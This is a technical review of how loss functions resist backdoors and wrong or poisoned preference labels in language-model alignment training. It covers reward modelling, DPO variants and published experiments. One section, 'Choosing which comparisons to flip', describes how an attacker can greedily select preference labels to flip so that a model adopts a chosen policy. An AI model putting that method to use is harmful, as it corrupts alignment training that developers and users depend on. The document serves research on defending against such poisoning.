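A robust loss can hinder or help a backdoor, depending on how quickly the network learns the trigger. Generalised cross-entropy gives less weight to examples that the network fits badly, which include the poisoned examples if the network learns the trigger late. If it learns the trigger early, the poisoned examples keep nearly all of their influence on training while difficult clean examples lose theirs.

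Networks usually learn triggers early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks and found that in each case the average loss on backdoored examples fell much faster than on clean ones during the first few epochs. The stronger the attack, the faster this loss fell. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases and suggests that this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model towards the same class, so their gradients point in similar directions. One exception in that benchmark was BadNets, an early attack with a simple visible trigger. The network learned its poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones.

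The few direct tests of robust losses disagree:

- On CIFAR-100 with 100 poisoned images, small local triggers worked almost 100% of the time under both cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy, according to *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023). They never worked under that paper's own loss, which gradually reduces the network's ability to fit the data as training goes on.
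- For language models that write code, Yang et al. (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, found that an attack's success rate rose to nearly 90% by the third epoch under cross-entropy. It stayed at 0 under generalised cross-entropy and under their own loss. Generalised cross-entropy also produced worse code.
- In *Setting the Trap* (2023), a higher q in generalised cross-entropy made part of a language model learn backdoored examples faster and fit clean ones worse.

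Underfitting may partly explain the result for code, since a network that learns less from its data can also fail to learn the trigger. That would account for both the failed attack and the lower quality, but the experiment does not distinguish underfitting from resistance to poisoning.

*Setting the Trap* uses the harmful effect as a defence. It attaches an extra module to the language model and trains it with generalised cross-entropy, so that the module learns the backdoor. Training of the main model then gives less weight to the examples that the module fits easily. On a dataset of film-review sentences, this kept the success rate of word triggers below 10%, even when 12.5% of the training data were poisoned.

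This is the reverse of the low-loss selection used against random label noise, which would keep the examples that implant a quickly learned backdoor. A trainer who does not know which kind of corruption to expect cannot tell from the loss alone whether to discard the examples the model fits worst or those it fits first. Discarding those it fits first would also fail against a trigger that the network learns slowly, as with BadNets in the benchmark.

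## Wrong and poisoned preference labels in language-model training

Language models learn from comparisons which answers people prefer. Each comparison has a prompt and two answers, and a person or another model marks the better one. This is a two-class problem in which the input is the pair of answers and the label is the recorded choice, so much of the two-class theory applies.

### Comparisons as two-class labels

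Reward modelling trains a network to give each answer a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of paired comparisons, answer a beats answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = r(a) − r(b). Training minimises the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage.

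Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It applies the same loss to the score

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the model in training and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The margin is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the other.

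Swapping the winner and the loser changes z to −z. The logistic loss is linear-odd, so a swap adds exactly z to the loss, and random swaps at rate η add ηz on average.

Most of the theory concerns log-linear policies, in which only the model's last layer is trained, using fixed features of the prompt and answer. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers, swapping the answers' labels adds βv to the gradient, whatever the parameter values. If the features have length at most 1 and a fraction ε of pairs are swapped, the earlier limit of εX/λ on the minimiser's shift becomes 2βε/λ. When the whole language model is trained, the added gradient changes as the parameters change, and the objective is not convex.

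### What disagreement reveals about the flip rate

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used public dataset of comparisons, is inconsistent.

The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which labels are flipped. If every pair had one right answer and each annotator erred independently at rate η, two annotators would disagree on 2η(1 − η) of the pairs, so 25% disagreement would mean an error rate of about 15%. But people can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 75% of people prefer the first answer, two people chosen at random disagree 37.5% of the time.

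With one label per pair, these explanations are hard to tell apart. A 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped at random and a 74% preference with no flips both produce a recorded preference of 74%. Any method that needs the flip rate therefore usually has to use a guess.

### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. For an assumed flip rate c below one half, it is

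L(z) = [(1 − c) ℓ(z) − c ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2c).

To check this, suppose that c equals the true rate η and that a pair has margin z in its correct order. The recorded order is correct with probability 1 − η and reversed with probability η, so the expected numerator is

(1 − η)[(1 − η) ℓ(z) − η ℓ(−z)] + η[(1 − η) ℓ(−z) − η ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2η) ℓ(z).

The terms in ℓ(−z) cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2η leaves the clean loss.

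For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to ℓ(z) − cz/(1 − 2c), so the correction adds c/(1 − 2c) to the pull of every pair, including the swapped ones. At c = 0.3, the pull rises from 0.98 to 1.73 for a pair with margin −4, and from 0.02 to 0.77 for a pair with margin 4. Like the unhinged loss, the corrected loss protects against swapped pairs by keeping up the influence of well-fitted pairs.

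The corrected loss also has no lower bound. It keeps falling as the margin of a recorded pair grows, so a network that can memorise its training set lowers the loss by fitting the swapped pairs too.

For log-linear policies whose training data cover every feature direction, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the parameter error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). Offsetting this takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many at η = 0.3 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

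### Label smoothing and wrong guesses

Label smoothing treats each recorded preference as slightly uncertain. Its loss is

(1 − c) ℓ(z) + c ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + cz.

Noise adds ηz to the expected loss. Smoothing increases this term, whereas the correction subtracts it. With unlimited data, smoothing therefore makes the model even less confident than noise alone would. Smoothing helps when data are limited, because the loss on a recorded pair is lowest at a margin of log((1 − c)/c), or 2.2 at c = 0.1, so training does not keep increasing the network's confidence in a wrong label.

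The next table shows the effect of a wrong guess when 90% of people prefer the first answer and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Each entry is the preference probability that a fully flexible model would learn from unlimited data.

| Loss | Assumed rate 10% | Assumed rate 20% (correct) | Assumed rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic (assumes no rate) | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Noise-corrected | 80% | 90% | No finite solution |
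| Label smoothing | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| Sigmoid (assumes no rate) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the assumed rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. An overestimate is more dangerous, because once the assumed rate exceeds the share of recorded labels that favour the less popular answer (26% here), the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Every method in the table still ranks the two answers correctly, as expected of a fully flexible model.

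### Symmetric losses for preferences

The sigmoid loss in the table needs no flip rate, but it loses all information about how strong a preference is. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that this is acceptable. They replace the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one, such as the sigmoid or ramp loss, and prove that a reward which ranks all answers correctly is enough to improve on the reference model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. The proof assumes unlimited data and guarantees some improvement, but not the best possible model.

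Class-conditional noise seems to cause less trouble with preference labels than in ordinary classification, because the "class" of a pair is only the position of the better answer. Nishimori and colleagues show that different error rates for the two positions combine into a single symmetric rate if an answer's position is unrelated to its content.

It does not cover one of their motivating examples, an annotator who favours one language model's answers over another's regardless of quality. This annotator makes errors only when the disfavoured model wrote the better answer. If the annotator gets 40% of such pairs wrong and all others right, a symmetric loss gives those pairs a weight of 0.2 and the rest a weight of 1. A reward model that cannot fit every pair may then learn the annotator's bias, and showing the answers in random order would not prevent this. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge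 a related limit, that annotators are more likely to mislabel pairs of similar answers.

Hölder-DPO, a loss from Fujisawa and colleagues, multiplies the DPO pull of a pair by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference and γ is a positive constant. Generalised cross-entropy uses the same factor, so here too the pull of a badly fitted pair approaches 0. Under plain DPO it approaches 1. With an assumed rate of wrong labels of 30%, it approaches 0.7 under label smoothing and 1.75 under noise correction.

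Hölder-DPO does not need the flip rate in advance, and Fujisawa and colleagues use it to estimate the rate and find likely errors. This assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero, which is reasonable for plain mistakes but not for pairs on which people are nearly evenly split.

### Tests with random flips

Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, a small open-weight language model, on 20,000 comparisons from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, after randomly flipping the preference labels on up to 40% of them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers.

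| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (plain DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Noise-corrected, true rate given | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss is the best of these in every column, but with 40% of the labels flipped, it gains only 2.5 points over plain DPO on one dataset and 5.2 on the other. About half of that gain appears even without added flips. The original datasets may contain enough errors to explain this, or the sigmoid loss may suit this kind of training for other reasons.

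Noise correction made no difference, even with the true flip rate, possibly because the models trained for only one pass through the data with β = 0.1, which may have kept the margins small. Near a margin of 0, the plain, smoothed and corrected losses are all nearly linear and differ mainly in slope, which acts like a change of step size.

Chowdhury and colleagues had found a much larger benefit in 2024. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them with flipped labels, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. The average score was 0.99 with noise correction, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. At this flip rate, the corrected loss has five times the gradient of the plain loss at margin 0, so faster training may account for part of the gain.

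As in image classification, the choice of loss matters more when training is longer. Nishimori and colleagues also trained a reward model for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was usually preferred. With 40% of labels flipped, the model ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly with the ramp loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss.

### Choosing which comparisons to flip

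An attacker who can edit preference data may want the model to adopt a particular policy, or way of answering. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how to choose which preference labels to flip when the policy is log-linear. Let g be the sum of the clean gradients at the attacker's target parameters. Each flip adds a fixed vector βv to that sum, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to −g. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. One of the paper's two methods builds the set greedily, at each step adding the flip whose vector is most closely aligned with the vector still needed to reach −g.

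Strong convexity makes the attack more reliable. If the flipped labels leave a gradient of length r at the target, training on a μ-strongly convex loss ends within r/μ of the target.

Each flip contributes a vector of length at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For a given target, g grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the minimum number of flips does too. If β = 1 and the average clean gradient at the target has length 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 5% of the pairs. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

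An attacker can often achieve the same effect with fewer label flips by choosing them more carefully. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a convex or linear programme that takes a poisoned dataset and searches for one with fewer flips that produces the same reward function. With logistic loss and a linear reward, such a dataset can exist because different sets of flips can produce the same mean operator, and therefore the same solution.

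These results do not show what percentage of flipped comparisons would redirect a full language model. They also concern attacks on the model's general behaviour. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger may need far less poisoned data.

### Robust losses against chosen flips

In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested several defences on 160,000 comparisons from the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They trained log-linear policies on fixed features from a small text encoder and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest feature differences, or with the greedy targeted attack.

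The table shows how far each policy is from the one that plain DPO learns on clean data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices among 100 candidate answers, so lower is better. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of pairs with high losses. WDPO penalises sensitivity to small changes in the features. In the three columns with flips, trimming removes the 30% of pairs with the largest feature differences before training, whether or not their labels look wrong. Yang and colleagues trimmed nothing in the column without flips, so one trimming row there matches plain DPO and the other matches DPO with the regulariser. When they did trim 30% of the clean data, without the regulariser, the divergence was 0.018.

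| Method | No flips | Random | Largest differences | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regulariser | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Noise-corrected | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with regulariser | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

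Noise correction is the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack. For a log-linear policy, the correction multiplies the labels' contribution to the gradient by 1/(1 − 2c), which is 2.5 at c = 0.3. On average, random flips shorten that contribution without changing its direction, so the correction restores its length. Targeted flips turn it toward the attacker's target, so the correction amplifies the attack. The corrected model's parameters ended 54 to 58 units from the clean solution, farther than the attacker's target, which was 40 units away.

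Yang and colleagues' experiment with Dr. DPO was in effect also a test of a symmetric loss against chosen flips. With the setting they used, Dr. DPO's objective is the negative logarithm of the average probability given to the recorded preferences. Minimising this is equivalent to minimising the average sigmoid loss, which is symmetric. Dr. DPO did much worse than plain DPO. Yang and colleagues point out that once a model fits the flipped pairs, the correct pairs that contradict them have high losses, so Dr. DPO gives them little weight.

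The regularised methods and WDPO resist the targeted attack much better, partly because they learn less from any labels. WDPO's distance from the clean policy is nearly the same in every column, as it would be if the model had never moved from its starting point. Trimming with a regulariser may also resist the attack partly because it learns less. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean solution on the other side of the starting point, so training began about 20.2 units from the clean solution. Under the targeted attack, the defended model ended 21.2 units away, so by this measure the untrained model was slightly better.

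Trimming works almost perfectly against flips on the pairs with the largest feature differences, because it removes exactly those pairs. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and trimming removed only 42% of them.

Yang and colleagues also prove that trimming keeps the parameters within B/μ of those from clean training, where B is the largest change in the gradient. But the value of B that a trainer can calculate without clean labels is larger for trimming than for plain DPO, because it adds the possible harm from discarding good data to the most harm the flips could do with no defence. For the regularised policy without trimming, the general bound 2βε/λ is also far too loose. With β = 1, λ = 0.001 and 30% of labels flipped, it allows a shift of 600.

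The regulariser does more good than harm only when the attack is large. In smaller experiments on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues varied the share of targeted flips. At 5%, plain DPO stayed closer to the clean policy than any regularised method, but at 20% and 30% the regularised methods were closer. The 5% attacks were weak because they cancelled less than a third of the gradient at the target, though a less ambitious target would need fewer flips.

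This comparison did not include label smoothing. Smoothing multiplies the labels' contribution by 1 − 2c, so it would probably weaken a targeted attack, but it would weaken the correct labels just as much. No published work appears to test label smoothing against flips chosen by an attacker, or to test noise correction or symmetric losses against such flips on a full language model. The closest experiment replaced the linear policy with a network of eight hidden units, still on fixed features. With 30% targeted flips, trimming alone again did worse than plain DPO, while trimming with a regulariser did better.
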